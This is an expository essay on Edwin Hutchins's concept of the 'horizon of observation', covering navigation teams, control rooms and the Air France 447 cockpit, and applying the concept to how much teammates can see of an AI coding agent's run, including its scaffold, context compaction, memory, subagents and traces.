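# Horizon of Observation and Visible Work in Human-AI Agent Teams

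## What a horizon of observation is, and what an AI agent scaffold contains

A horizon of observation is the part of a team's work that a given member can see or hear as it happens. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins used the term for navigation teams on US Navy ships, and argued that these horizons affect how well a team catches mistakes, coordinates and trains newcomers. The idea now also applies to the many teams that hand part of their work to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer and report back at the end.

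A junior sailor stands on the bridge of a ship coming into port. A crewmate reads out a bearing, the compass direction of a landmark on shore, and the person plotting the ship's position on the chart answers that the number can't be right. The crewmate looks again and reads out another. The junior sailor took no part in this but has heard what a wrong bearing sounds like and how the team corrects one. By contrast, a junior developer opens a finished code change that a colleague requested from an AI agent before going into a meeting. Nobody watched the agent work, and the junior developer receives only the code and a short message describing it. The code may be fine, but the agent might also have misread a file or tried two other repairs and dropped them, and the junior developer would never know.

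### Where the term comes from

Hutchins came to the subject more or less by accident. In November 1980 he was aboard a Navy ship to study its steam plant crew, and went up to the navigation bridge for the last hours of the voyage. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, mentions in passing a chief boiler technician from that trip who had served 21 years on Navy ships and had never been on deck to see one arrive in port or leave it. The technician made the same voyages as the navigators, but their work was wholly outside his horizon of observation. Hutchins began the study itself in 1984 as a civilian psychologist at a Navy research centre in San Diego. He meant to study how individuals think at work, but decided after his first period at sea that the thinking was spread across the team.

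Hutchins and the psychologist Colleen Seifert gave an early account in *Learning from Error* (1989), which describes the horizon of observation in a parenthesis as "who has access to what behavior of others". Hutchins took up the idea again in a 1990 book chapter. According to AcaWiki's online summary of that chapter, *The technology of team navigation*, the horizon lets team members see one another's work and step in, and the crew's tools and conversations are open enough to allow this. Later researchers made the term standard in the analysis of teamwork. In *Using the DiCoT framework for integrated multimodal analysis in mixed-reality training environments*, Vatral, Biswas and colleagues (2022) studied nurses practising on a computer-controlled manikin. The horizon of observation is the sixth of their method's eighteen principles, and they define it as the information that a person can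 see or hear.

The wording shifted slightly between 1989 and 2022, from other people's behaviour to information in general. The difference hardly matters on a ship's bridge, because sailors get so much of their information from what other sailors do and say. It does matter with an AI agent, where the older wording is the stricter test. A developer can have plenty of information, with every file the agent touched open on the screen, and still have no access to the agent's behaviour, such as the order of its steps, what it tried and what it assumed.

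The term is based on the theory of distributed cognition. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, argue that researchers should look for cognitive processes wherever people and things work together on a task, not only inside one person's head. Their units of study include a ship's bridge and an airliner's cockpit. On this view, a team has abilities that nobody could predict from its members' individual abilities. We can apply the theory to software agents without assuming that they think as people do, because it already treats charts and cockpit instruments as working parts of the system.

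### Visible work

Visible work is work that others can watch or inspect in progress, rather than know only by its result. Researchers who study how people use computers together have worried about invisible work for decades. In 1995, Lucy Suchman argued for observing work as people really do it before designing systems around it. Her starting point, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Making Work Visible*, was that scholars of work did not seem to know much about how people do their jobs. Star and Strauss (1999) held in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that no work is visible or invisible by nature. People always judge it from indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and which indicators count depends on the setting.

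The finished code change the junior developer has is an indicator in this sense, but it shows little of the work behind it. *A Web on the Wind*, the introduction to the journal issue that opens with Star and Strauss's article, treats visibility as neither good nor bad in itself, and as relative to a person's position in an organisation. Both revealing and concealing work can have drawbacks.

### How an agent runs

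A language model on its own only continues text. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and acting on what they return. The agent scaffold is the software around the model: its instructions, memory and tools, the code that manages what text it receives, and any other agents the software starts. Engineers also call this software a harness, though some distinguish the two terms. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) explains that they use "scaffold" for the parts that exist before the model starts and "harness" for everything that surrounds it. This distinction is hard to maintain because the harness keeps rebuilding those parts while the agent runs. "Scaffold" can cover both, and "harness" in a company's documentation usually means the same thing.

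Suppose a developer types "fix the failing tests". The example comes from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, that AI company's guide to its coding agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes in more detail how Codex, the coding agent of the rival company OpenAI, handles such a request, and the steps are much the same:

1. The scaffold puts the request at the end of a longer text. Codex starts with general instructions and a list of the available tools, then adds the folders that the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder. The developer's four words come last.
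2. The scaffold sends the whole text to the model. It has to fit into the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one step. Engineers measure the window in tokens, short pieces of text, and whatever the model generates at that step counts towards the limit too.
3. The model generates reasoning text, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it acts or answers (also called chain of thought). Then it usually generates a tool call. The call is itself only text: it names a tool and supplies the details, such as the command that starts the tests.
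4. The scaffold carries out the call, since the model cannot run anything itself.
5. The scaffold adds the tool result, in this case the error messages from the tests, to the end of the text and sends everything back to the model.
6. The cycle repeats while the agent finds the relevant files, reads them, edits one and runs the tests again. When the model generates a message for the user and no further tool call, the run is over. That message is the final report.

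Bolin points out that a single request could set off hundreds of tool calls. The final report may be as short as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The changed files are usually what the developer wanted, but they contain only the result of the run, not the steps that led to it.

The context window works as a kind of horizon for the agent. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness solely by its aim of giving the model, at every step, everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. According to *Beyond the Model* (2026), the interface of the agent's tools also determines which parts of a software project the model can observe. All of this engineering concerns the model's view of the work. People's view of it is a separate design question, so a scaffold that works well for the model may still serve the team badly.

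### Compression, memory and subagents

Long runs outgrow the window. After each tool result, the scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) compares the length of the accumulated text with a threshold and, if the text is too long, compresses it before continuing, which engineers call compaction. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the compressed version is a summary that keeps the user's requests and the key pieces of code, while detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Codex at first had the model write such a summary. Bolin describes how it now receives a shorter list of items from OpenAI's servers, one of which is encrypted, so the operator cannot read everything the agent carries forward. Either way, the agent continues from a substitute for the earlier conversation, and an instruction the developer remembers giving may no longer be in the window.

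Memory is the information that carries over from one run to the next. A new Claude Code session starts with a fresh window, and the scaffold then loads a file of project instructions, which people can write, and notes that the agent saved for itself in earlier sessions. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes load at the start, whichever limit comes first. Other scaffolds keep memory in searchable files or small databases. A run can therefore depend on text that no one on the team wrote and that perhaps no one has opened.

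A subagent is an agent that another agent starts. It has its own context window and reports a result back. *RocketSmith* (2026), which describes the use of agents in 3D-printing high-powered rockets, gives the usual reason for using subagents, which is to keep exploratory work from cluttering the main agent's window. Only a summary of the subagent's final response goes back. The main agent therefore sees the result but none of the steps, much like the junior developer working with an agent. A developer who read the main agent's entire window would not see those steps either. An agent can delegate many times in one run, and each time its window receives only a summary of the work.

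A run's intermediate state is everything the scaffold holds or produces between the request and the final result: reasoning text, tool calls and their results, summaries, memory files and the subagents' context windows. A trace is the narrower record of reasoning, actions and tool results that a system shows or stores for people. Scaffolds commonly keep a trace. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) includes an auditable record of events as one part of a harness, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the harness responsible for logging every step. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's computer. Products differ in how much of a run the trace covers and how much of the trace they show on screen.

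So the record that the junior developer lacks may well exist on the laptop of the colleague who was in the meeting. An agent's work is in one respect easier to inspect than a sailor's, because most of it is text that a computer can save. But the sailor's colleagues overheard him while doing their own jobs, with almost no extra effort, whereas a trace helps only someone who has access to it, thinks to open it and has time to read it.

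### The people around a run

The operator is the person who starts an agent's run and can steer it. In Claude Code, the operator can stop the agent with a keystroke or type a correction that reaches the model once the current tool calls finish. An operator who stays at the screen has a wider horizon than anyone else on the team, but loses most of it on leaving for a meeting and then has only the trace.

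A teammate is a person in the same team who did not start the run but depends on its result. Teammates may not know that a run is under way, let alone that it has gone wrong, and they cannot stop it.

The reviewer judges the result after the run is over and before the team relies on it. They have the changed files, the final report and, if somebody passes it on, the trace. The reviewer can send the work back, but cannot redirect it at the point where it went wrong.

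A novice is someone still learning the work, and may be in any of these positions. The junior developer is a novice and a teammate, and also becomes a reviewer if the team asks them for an approval. Novices need a separate term for two reasons. They get less from the same trace, because they may look at a mistake without recognising it. They also need more from it than a correct result, because one day they will have to do or check such work themselves.

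### What Hutchins tied to the horizon

Hutchins claims that the horizon of observation affects error detection, coordination and learning. Seifert and Hutchins argue that the more of a team's activity others can observe or overhear, the higher the potential rate of error detection. The rate is only potential because, in their account, detection also requires knowledge of the process, attention and a useful perspective. Hutchins also argues that people who can see how a colleague's part is going can fit their own work to it and help where needed. Novices, in his account, learn by witnessing other people's mistakes and the corrections that follow, and can take part in every area of the task they can physically perceive.

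Seifert and Hutchins also note that a wide horizon distracts people, and they knew of no way to quantify the trade-off. The distraction could be severe for a team whose agents make hundreds of tool calls per request.

The evidence on whether any of this holds for teams that include agents comes from field studies of human teams, inspection of agent systems, controlled experiments, interviews and usage logs from people who work with agents, and studies of what people learn or forget when AI does the work.

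## Field studies of ship navigation teams

Hutchins based his claims about the horizon of observation on ethnography. He went to sea and watched crews do their normal jobs instead of giving them tasks in a laboratory. In *Navigating US Navy Ships*, he explains that he was a navigator himself and wanted to know how crews did the job on the bridge. He and Seifert went on to observe navigation teams on several ships during real operations. They took notes on every ship, made long audio recordings on two, and recorded sound and video on another. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins changed the names of the ship and the sailors but transcribed all their talk directly from the recordings.

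Hutchins (1993) writes in *Learning to navigate* that one person usually navigates alone on a long passage, and that the work may go on for weeks or months. A team takes over when the ship enters or leaves port, or otherwise has little room to manoeuvre, because the calculations may then be too much for one person. The researchers observed both arrangements, but their findings about catching errors come from the teams.

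### Fixing a position

Close to land, a navigation team finds the ship's position by measuring the bearings of landmarks on shore. Charles Bazerman describes the procedure in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's book. On the ship that Hutchins calls the Palau, up to ten people took part, and they usually repeated the whole cycle every three minutes:

1. A sailor announces over the telephone circuit that it is time to take bearings.
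2. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks that the team has already chosen. Each looks through a telescopic sight with a compass scale in it and reads off a number of degrees.
3. The bearing takers report their numbers over the circuit, taking care not to talk over anyone else.
4. The recorder, who is on the bridge, writes each bearing in a log and repeats it aloud.
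5. The plotter sets the bearing on a hoey, a protractor with a movable arm, and places it on the chart so that the arm passes through the landmark. He then draws a pencil line along the arm, near where he expects the ship to be.
6. The plotter does the same with the other two bearings. The three lines form a small triangle, which gives the ship's position, or "fix".

Each pencil line is a line of position, meaning the ship must be somewhere on it. Meanwhile, other people measure the water's depth and watch the radar, and the team compares these readings with the fix from time to time. The navigator and an assistant supervise.

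Nobody is aware of all of this at once, as Bazerman points out. A bearing taker stands alone on a wing of the bridge, away from the chart, and the plotter relies on numbers from people outside. But their horizons overlap, mainly because they do much of their work by talking. Each bearing goes over a circuit several people share, and the recorder repeats it to everyone nearby. The crew's stations are also close together. According to University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a summary based on Hutchins's book, this lets senior crew members oversee the juniors. The summary adds that the instruments hold a reading only until the next one replaces it, and that the roles are the only explicit record of who did which task. Someone who was not there can consult little more than the log and the chart.

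### Why the plotter draws three lines

A position on a chart has two unknowns, such as latitude and longitude, and each bearing supplies one equation. Two lines that are not parallel cross at exactly one point, so a plotter with two bearings gets a single position even when one of them is wrong. If nobody has made a mistake, a third bearing adds almost nothing, because its line passes through or very near the point where the other two cross. A mistake makes the three lines form a larger triangle.

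If a bearing taker reports 130 degrees instead of 120 for a landmark 2 nautical miles (about 3,700 metres) away, the plotter's line still passes through the landmark but is rotated by 10 degrees. Near the ship, this shifts the line by roughly the distance times the angle in radians, 3,700 × 0.175, or about 650 metres. With only one other line, crossing it at a right angle, the plotter would get a fix 650 metres from the ship's real position with no sign of the error. With two other lines, and all three crossing at 60 degrees, he would get a triangle with sides of about 750 metres. On a 1:20,000 chart each side would be nearly 4 centimetres long, so he would almost certainly notice it.

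The plotter can tell from a large triangle that there is an error, but not which bearing is wrong, because shifting any one of the three lines to the point where the other two cross would make the triangle disappear. He has to get the bearings checked, or compare the possible positions with where the ship should be by now.

The method is also poor at detecting small errors. A misreading of 1 degree at the same distance moves the line by only 65 metres. The method can fail completely when all three bearings are off by the same angle, for example because of a faulty compass. Such an error normally enlarges the triangle too, but if the ship and the three landmarks lie on one circle, the three wrong lines still meet at a single point.

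### Many errors, nearly all caught

All the teams did their job satisfactorily, and their final output showed little sign of trouble. When Seifert and Hutchins examined the teams' work closely, they found "surprisingly high rates of error", but the teams had detected and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves.

Seifert and Hutchins attribute the errors mainly to learning on the job rather than carelessness. A navigation team steadily loses experienced people and gains inexperienced ones, so it has to train its members while it brings the ship in, and some of them will make mistakes as they learn. Seifert and Hutchins therefore ask how a team can benefit from its errors, as well as how it can keep the error rate low.

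The finding matters to any team that sees only finished work. A correct plot could come from a team that made no errors or from one that made twenty and caught them all. The difference matters once the people who catch the errors leave.

Seifert and Hutchins's 1988 report, an earlier version of *Learning from Error*, does not give the number of bearings, mistakes or corrections, so a reader cannot tell whether the teams got one bearing in ten wrong or one in a hundred. Another reason "virtually all" is hard to check is that observers often learn of an error from the team's reaction to it. If a bearing taker misread the scale by a degree and nobody noticed, the audio tape would contain only a normal-sounding number. The teams therefore probably caught a smaller share of errors than the researchers thought, at least for small errors. I doubt that many large ones escaped, because the next fix,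 three minutes later, would have put the ship in an impossible place.

A mariner on the gCaptain forum recognised Hutchins's account from experience on US Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987, but noted that Hutchins's 1990 article leaves out a second team, which plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time. Hutchins's book does mention this team. The radar team would have provided another check on errors that everyone on the bridge missed. Seifert and Hutchins do not separate the radar team's contribution from the bridge team's.

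### The four conditions of error detection

Seifert and Hutchins list four things that a person needs in order to detect an error:

- Access: they can see or hear the faulty action, or some sign of it.
- Knowledge: they know the process, or at least have some expectation of the correct outcome.
- Attention: they actually monitor the action and compare it with what they expect.
- Perspective: they think about the task in a way that makes this kind of error noticeable.

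A bearing taker who reports 130 instead of 120 has the best access to the evidence of the error, having just looked at the scale and the landmark, and knows what the team will do with the number. But bearing takers often work as what Seifert and Hutchins call "meter readers". They may treat a bearing as just three digits to read off and pass on, and they have little reason to ask whether the landmark could lie in that direction. The plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction to draw the line, which requires the attention and perspective that the bearing taker lacked. As a result, an error that the bearing taker could have caught gets as far as the plotter.

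As a remedy, Seifert and Hutchins suggest replacing the bearing takers' partial scale with a display of the full 360 degrees, to remind them that the number is a direction. They also see a risk that bearing takers who know which numbers are plausible may start to see the numbers they expect, and the plotter would lose an independent reading.

Knowledge is one of the conditions for detecting errors, and Navy navigation teams meet it through the order in which people learn the jobs. Novices start with the simplest jobs, which involve collecting data, and later move on to jobs that process it. A bearing travels in the same direction, from the person who reads it to the people who record, plot and evaluate it. Whoever receives a bearing has therefore usually taken bearings and knows from experience how they go wrong. Seifert and Hutchins observe that people with access to an error also know the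 processes that could have produced it. They call this especially favourable for detecting errors and working out their causes, but say that it isn't a necessary feature of such teams, and apparently nobody intended it.

This part of the account does not automatically apply to human-AI teams. A person who has never done the work they are checking may have complete access to it and still lack the knowledge to judge it, as when a novice reviews an agent's code. One answer is to train people in one another's jobs. Hutchins regarded the overlap in the crew's knowledge as the source of the team's strength. According to AcaWiki, he argued in the 1990 chapter that this overlap makes the team robust when a member fails.

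### The evaluator

Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who takes no part in the calculations. The evaluator watches the team work and judges the result, including whether the position on the chart matches what is visible outside the window. Seifert and Hutchins argue that without an evaluator, the team could not count on anyone to make that comparison. They see the same arrangement in ship captains and senior airliner captains, who monitor a task more than they perform it.

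The evaluator could have been doing calculations instead. Another person calculating might reduce the number of errors, whereas an evaluator raises the share that the team catches. Seifert and Hutchins observed an evaluator on one ship and also found that someone outside the calculation often notices an error much later than a person doing it could have. Unlike a reviewer of finished work, though, the evaluator is in the room throughout and sees the process as well as the product.

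### Open tools and open interaction

How much a bystander can follow depends partly on the equipment. Hutchins calls a tool open if other people can follow the work by watching someone use it. *Enaction, imagination, and insight* (Hutchins, 2007) gives a good example in its account of the "three-minute rule", which navigators use to calculate speed. A nautical mile is very nearly 2,000 yards, so 100 yards is a twentieth of a mile, and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour. The number of hundreds of yards a ship covers in three minutes is therefore its speed in knots. The navigator spans the distance between two fixes taken three minutes apart with dividers, moves them to the chart's scale, reads 1,500 yards and says "15 knots".

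A sailor standing at the chart table can see which two fixes the navigator chose, whether the dividers slipped on the way to the scale, and where the point came down. If the navigator typed the same problem into a calculator, the sailor would see only finger movements and the result.

Interaction is open when team members deal with each other where the rest can hear them and join in. The best documented example is an emergency that Hutchins happened to film. A large ship was entering a narrow channel when its main gyrocompass failed. The team could no longer read true bearings directly, and had to calculate each one from the magnetic compass:

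true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

The relative bearing is the landmark's direction measured from the ship's heading. Variation is the local difference between magnetic and true north. Deviation is a small error from the ship's own magnetism, which changes with the heading, and the crew keep a table of it near the compass. The team tried various ways of doing the sum and plotted 38 lines of position before the plotter realised they had left out deviation.

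During this time the triangles were far too large, and the plotter complained about them loudly to a colleague. The team checked the three lines one by one and found no error. Each bearing could have been read correctly and still be missing the same 3 degrees. At 2 nautical miles, an error of that size moves a line by about 190 metres.

The plotter then slid the hoey around on the chart, looking for lines that would make the triangle smaller. Turning one line slightly clockwise helped, and so did turning another. While setting the hoey for the third line, he stopped, said to himself, "I know what he's doing!" and went to look at the deviation table. He came back telling himself to "add three to everything". The sailor who timed the bearings overheard and asked whether this was because they were now taking relative bearings. The plotter said no, it was because the ship was on a southwest heading.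 He added 3 degrees to all three bearings and got a small triangle.

The timer's question took a few seconds. He had guessed wrongly why the numbers were changing. Nobody was trying to teach him, and he discovered his mistake only because he could hear the plotter thinking aloud.

The case also shows that the four conditions do not guarantee a quick solution. The plotter had access to the error on every fix and was paying attention. He also had the knowledge, since, as Hutchins notes, all navigators know about deviation. He knew at once that something was wrong but still needed dozens of lines to find the cause.

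In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) is less interested in the plotter's insight than in how the team reorganised its work during the crisis. He argues against the common-sense view that people first design a way of working and then carry it out.

### How novices learn from errors

Seifert and Hutchins describe a novice navigator who has to work out at noon how much further west the ship can sail and still be back in harbour by 16:00. The harbour entrance lies directly to the east. The novice measures how far the ship can travel in an hour and marks off four of those lengths on the chart, going west from the harbour entrance.

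The paper gives no speed or distance, but made-up numbers can show what went wrong. If the ship travels at 10 knots and is 10 nautical miles out, it can cover 40 miles in the four hours before 16:00. Going *x* miles further west means coming back *x* + 10 miles, so 2*x* + 10 = 40 and *x* = 15. Seifert and Hutchins describe the same method in terms of time. The ship needs one hour to get home, which leaves three, and it can spend half of those going west. That is an hour and a half, or 15 miles.

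The novice's mark is 40 miles from the harbour and 30 miles beyond the ship. The ship would reach the mark at 15:00, take four hours to return, and enter the harbour at 19:00, three hours late.

A more experienced sailor who was watching said that if the captain wanted to be back by then, "he's not going to go west from now until he hits this point!" The comment shows that the sailor had worked out what the novice was thinking. The novice had used the right tool and had correctly answered the more familiar question of how far from harbour a ship can be if it has four hours to get home. He had overlooked that the ship also needs time to reach that point. Someone who knows this can explain the answer starting from what the novice already understands.

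The marks on the chart, four equal steps starting at the harbour entrance, made the misunderstanding much easier to identify because they were almost a written record of it. If the novice had only said "30 miles", the observer might have known that the answer was wrong, but would have had to guess why.

Novices on the bridge learn from errors in more ways than this one:

- As performers, they make their own mistakes, and either notice them or have someone more experienced put them right.
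- As observers, they see and hear other people's mistakes and the corrections that follow.
- As detectors, they catch mistakes in other people's work, which is practice in checking and confirms what they know.
- As teachers, they explain a correction to someone else.

If every novice worked alone with an instructor, the only kind of learning left would be that of the person performing the task. The other kinds require a horizon of observation that includes colleagues' work. People who are already competent also benefit, because they hear how others give corrections and may have to give them one day.

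UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 6*, a reading guide for students, explains that experienced navigators also divide up the work so that a newcomer can do something useful almost at once. One of the guide's questions is why a team might be better off with some errors than with none. Seifert and Hutchins would answer that a team's errors show what its novices need to be taught, and that correcting an error gives practice to the people who correct it.

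How much a novice learns from a correction depends on its quality, however, and many that Seifert and Hutchins heard were little more than complaints or orders to do better. The person who notices a mistake usually has their own job to do, and may not have the time or a free communication channel to explain it properly. An explanation given later is less useful. If nobody corrects the mistake, repeating the task makes the wrong method more familiar. A wide horizon of observation therefore gives a novice chances to learn, but how much they learn also depends on how busy their teammates are.

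### What a wide horizon costs

Besides the distraction that comes with a wide horizon, Seifert and Hutchins describe a problem with workload. When a team is very busy, its members probably make more errors because of the stress and have less attention to spare for catching one another's mistakes.

Other drawbacks come from the arrangements that make a wide horizon useful. Overlapping knowledge requires the Navy to train several people for each job, although only one of them does it at a time. When a team tolerates errors as opportunities to learn, catching and repairing them takes time and effort, and the ship's performance may suffer meanwhile. Seifert and Hutchins's account does not quantify these trade-offs, so it supports the direction of each effect but not a recommendation about how wide a horizon should be.

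Hutchins used communities of simple neural networks to simulate how patterns of communication affect a group of people, and concluded that more communication is not always better. The bearing taker's case suggests that this is partly because an independent check is worth less once the person making it knows what everyone else expects.

### What the ship studies cannot show

The main weakness of these studies is that they lack a comparison. Every team that Hutchins and Seifert describe had a shared bridge, three lines of position, overlapping training and a strict chain of command, all of which plausibly help to catch errors. Isolating the effect of the horizon of observation would require narrowing it while leaving the rest in place, for example by moving the plotter into a closed room with a silent display. Hutchins and Seifert did not do this, and could hardly have done it on a warship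 entering port. Their claim that more observable work means a higher *potential* rate of detection is a sensible inference from watching errors get caught, but they did not measure it.

Ships may also be an unusually good setting for noticing colleagues' mistakes. Bazerman stresses that navigators have developed and regulated their procedures over centuries, and that crew members have to fit themselves into fixed roles. He contrasts this with most studies of cooperative work, where people improvise much more. A plotter knows what the next person is supposed to do at every moment, so a deviation stands out. A colleague's mistake is harder to see when there are many reasonable ways to do the job.

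Reviewers of *Cognition in the Wild* mostly admired the fieldwork and argued about the theory. The sharpest critic, Graham Button (1997), describes the volume as two books "uneasily moored alongside one another". He praises the first, an ethnography of navigation that he thinks few people could have written without being able to navigate. He rejects the second, which argues for extending cognitive science to social life. Hutchins describes the navigation team as a computational machine whose architecture is its social organisation, but Button argues that the description of the sailors' work would be just as convincing without such language. In his view, sociologists already had ways of explaining how people coordinate their actions, and Hutchins does not show what cognitive science adds.

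I think Button is largely right about the vocabulary, but his objection does little to weaken the concept of the horizon of observation. The concept describes who can see and hear what, and it would survive in Button's stripped-down version of the book. We can say that the timer overheard the plotter, and that a technician below deck could not have, without believing that the team is a computer. The objection is a bigger problem for general laws about teams drawn from such observations. The computational theory might have justified applying the lessons of one ship to very different settings. Without it, we need evidence from those settings.

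The sociologist Bruno Latour, in the same symposium as Bazerman, was far more enthusiastic and thought Hutchins had built a better laboratory on deck than psychologists had indoors. But he objected that Hutchins stops too early, at the edge of the ship. Engineers and cartographers had already arranged the landmarks and charts to match, and the navigators depended on that work but saw only its result, so even a team with an excellent horizon of observation takes a lot on trust.

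The recordings also leave some room for interpretation. They can show where the plotter put his thumb and what he said, but viewers have to infer what he was thinking, as his shipmates did. *Cognition in the Wild* analyses the gyrocompass failure without explaining how the plotter noticed the missing term. *Robust Embodied Navigation* describes Hutchins's later grant to digitise his videos and study how the crews adapted to disturbances. In a 2007 article, Hutchins bases an explanation on the plotter's hand movements, proposing that the feeling of turning the hoey clockwise combined with the sight of its scale to suggest a slightly larger number. He marks the crucial steps as speculation.

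## Field studies of workplaces where technology changed what colleagues could see

In other workplaces, new equipment changed what colleagues could see or hear of one another's work, which allows comparisons that were not possible in the ship studies. The comparisons are rough, because new equipment usually changes the job as well and the researchers could not control the conditions in each workplace. Unlike the navigation studies, these cases include automation that does part of a team's work and shows people only some of what it is doing.

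### Overhearing in London Underground control rooms

Around 1990, the sociologists Christian Heath and Paul Luff recorded audio and video in the London Underground's line control rooms. Computer systems for joint work had often failed, and in *Collaboration and control*, Heath and Luff (1992) explored the suggestion that designers knew too little about how people ordinarily work together.

In the control room for the Bakerloo Line, a line controller kept the gaps between trains even and revised the timetable when something went wrong. An information assistant beside the controller told passengers what to expect. Both could see a long diagram with lights showing where the trains were, and camera pictures of the platforms. They also had telephones, a train radio and a paper timetable.

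Heath, Knoblauch and Luff (2000), in *Technology and social interaction*, describe the response to a suspect package at a station. Staff may have to evacuate passengers, empty trains, close a section of the line and reschedule the crews, and nobody has time to brief anyone else. So they make their work audible. A controller speaking to a driver by radio pronounces certain words so that colleagues can pick them up. While revising the timetable, the controller talks through the changes aloud, apparently to nobody. As a result, according to *Control Rooms*, Martin's overview of this kind of research, the assistant could prepare an announcement while the controller was still talking to the driver.

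The same habits helped staff catch oversights. AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, a summary of an earlier paper on the study, describes a controller who was on the telephone and had not reacted to a crisis on the line. The assistant glanced rapidly back and forth between the line diagram and a monitor to attract the controller's attention. Heath and Luff call this mutual monitoring "surreptitious". Each person follows the other's work while seeming to attend only to their own, and keeps corrections subtle to avoid intruding on the other's job.

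On the ship, procedure required the recorder to repeat each bearing aloud, while control room staff talked to themselves as an unwritten practice. A horizon of observation therefore depends partly on what people do for one another, within limits set by the layout of the room. If team members stopped talking aloud, the team could lose much of its horizon even in the same room.

Heath and Luff also expected that giving each person a separate display would reduce awareness, because colleagues would lose the signal they get from seeing someone glance at a shared screen. They preferred an electronic timetable that staff could mark with a pen, so that each change would immediately reach everyone using it. These were predictions based on watching people use shared displays. The study describes how staff caught oversights but gives no error rate to compare with another room's.

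Shared displays were not enough either. According to AcaWiki's summary, staff also needed to know the "natural history of the day", meaning the crises and timetable changes so far, to make sense of each other's cues. An assistant who arrived during a disruption could hear the same muttered numbers and understand much less.

### From paper to computer

Air traffic controllers followed one another's work through paper strips. Each flight had a strip with its number, times and route, and controllers amended it as they redirected the flight. Martin explains that colleagues could see from the alterations how a flight had changed and who had made the decision. The strips were displayed together, so anyone could see the list of flights at a glance, and a controller could push a strip out of line to mark a problem.

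Sociologists and computer scientists at Lancaster University tried to design electronic strips that would preserve these features. They produced prototypes, but the work did not lead to a new system in use. Part of the difficulty was that a database could hold every number on a strip without showing who had changed them or that the strip was sticking out.

By 2000 almost all British family doctors' practices had computer systems meant largely to replace the paper record card, with the same sections for symptoms, diagnosis and treatment. Many doctors kept using the cards as well. Heath and colleagues explain that small changes in how doctors recorded a diagnosis made it harder to form an overall impression of the illness and to pick up what a colleague was hinting at in the notes. By requiring formal entries, the designers had unintentionally removed the flexibility that doctors used to communicate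 with each other.

A teammate who opens an agent's trace is more like these doctors than like the control room staff. The doctors were never in the room with the colleague whose notes they read, so the record was their entire horizon of observation. They learned less about their colleague's thinking from a complete set of correctly categorized facts than they had from a few handwritten lines.

The change from paper went worst at the London Ambulance Service, where a computer dispatch system caused chaos until the service went back to paper. The official inquiry criticised managers for assuming that a computer system could by itself change how people worked. Heath and colleagues use the failure to argue that designers neglect working practices. The failure is weak evidence about horizons of observation, though, because a dispatch system can fail for many reasons unrelated to what dispatchers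 see of each other.

Martin's account of other ambulance control rooms is more useful here. Each dispatcher covered one sector but could also see lists of the ambulances for the whole region and a map-like display of their status. A dispatcher with time to spare could see from these when a neighbour was overloaded and offer to help. When the service was overstretched, dispatchers and supervisors still had to talk to pool what they knew about road conditions and how stressed the drivers were, which the displays did not show.

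### The cockpit of Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

In many older airliners the two pilots' control columns are linked, so when one pilot pulls, the other pilot's column moves too. A330 pilots use small sidesticks at the outer edges of the cockpit, and moving one does not move the other. BEA notes that neither pilot can easily observe what the other is doing with the stick.

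Two copilots were at the controls while the captain rested. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The less experienced copilot took manual control and raised the nose abruptly and much too far. He never said what he was trying to do. The other copilot, whose job was now to monitor him, turned to the fault messages and was unaware that the aircraft had begun to climb. It climbed at up to 7,000 feet (about 2,100 metres) a minute.

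The monitoring pilot discovered the climb by checking the instruments against each other, and told his colleague to go down. The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose somewhat, but the way he moved the stick kept the aircraft climbing. The monitoring pilot probably took the lower nose as a sign that his colleague was correcting the problem. After attending to the flight path for twelve seconds, he went back to looking for the fault. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could keep flying.

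With linked controls, the monitoring pilot might have noticed the column coming back towards him in the first seconds, even while he was reading messages. Later, he might also have noticed that his colleague had agreed to descend but was not doing so.

Sources disagree on how much this affected the outcome. A commentator in Smithsonian Magazine believes the design was a major contributor to the accident. BEA is more cautious, mentioning the sidesticks together with the difficulty of judging the aircraft's attitude at night and in cloud, and leaving them out of the chain of events in its synopsis.

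BEA has good reason to be cautious. The monitoring pilot saw the climb on his instruments and gave instructions that BEA considers sufficient for the short term, but the aircraft still stalled. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Almost all the crews who heard the warning in similar earlier incidents found it surprising and irrelevant. Seifert and Hutchins list knowledge, attention and a useful perspective alongside access, and this crew was short of all of them. The pilots could also have made up for the sidesticks by talking, as the Underground controllers did, but BEA finds that they mostly failed to tell each other what they intended.

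### What the aircraft's computers showed the pilots

The pilots had an even poorer view of the automation. The flight control computers had registered the sudden drop in measured speeds through a check designed to detect blocked probes. The screen for fault messages then showed that the autopilot and automatic thrust were off and that the controls had switched to a mode with fewer protections, but no message identified the unreliable speed readings as the cause. One message gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, which could lead a crew to think the danger was flying too fast.

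The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show a pilot where to point the nose, was just as hard to understand. The bars vanished and reappeared several times without any action by the crew. When they came back shortly before the stall, their guidance had changed from holding the cruising altitude to climbing at 1,400 feet a minute. A pilot could learn this only by reading a separate indicator of the active mode. BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow the bars.

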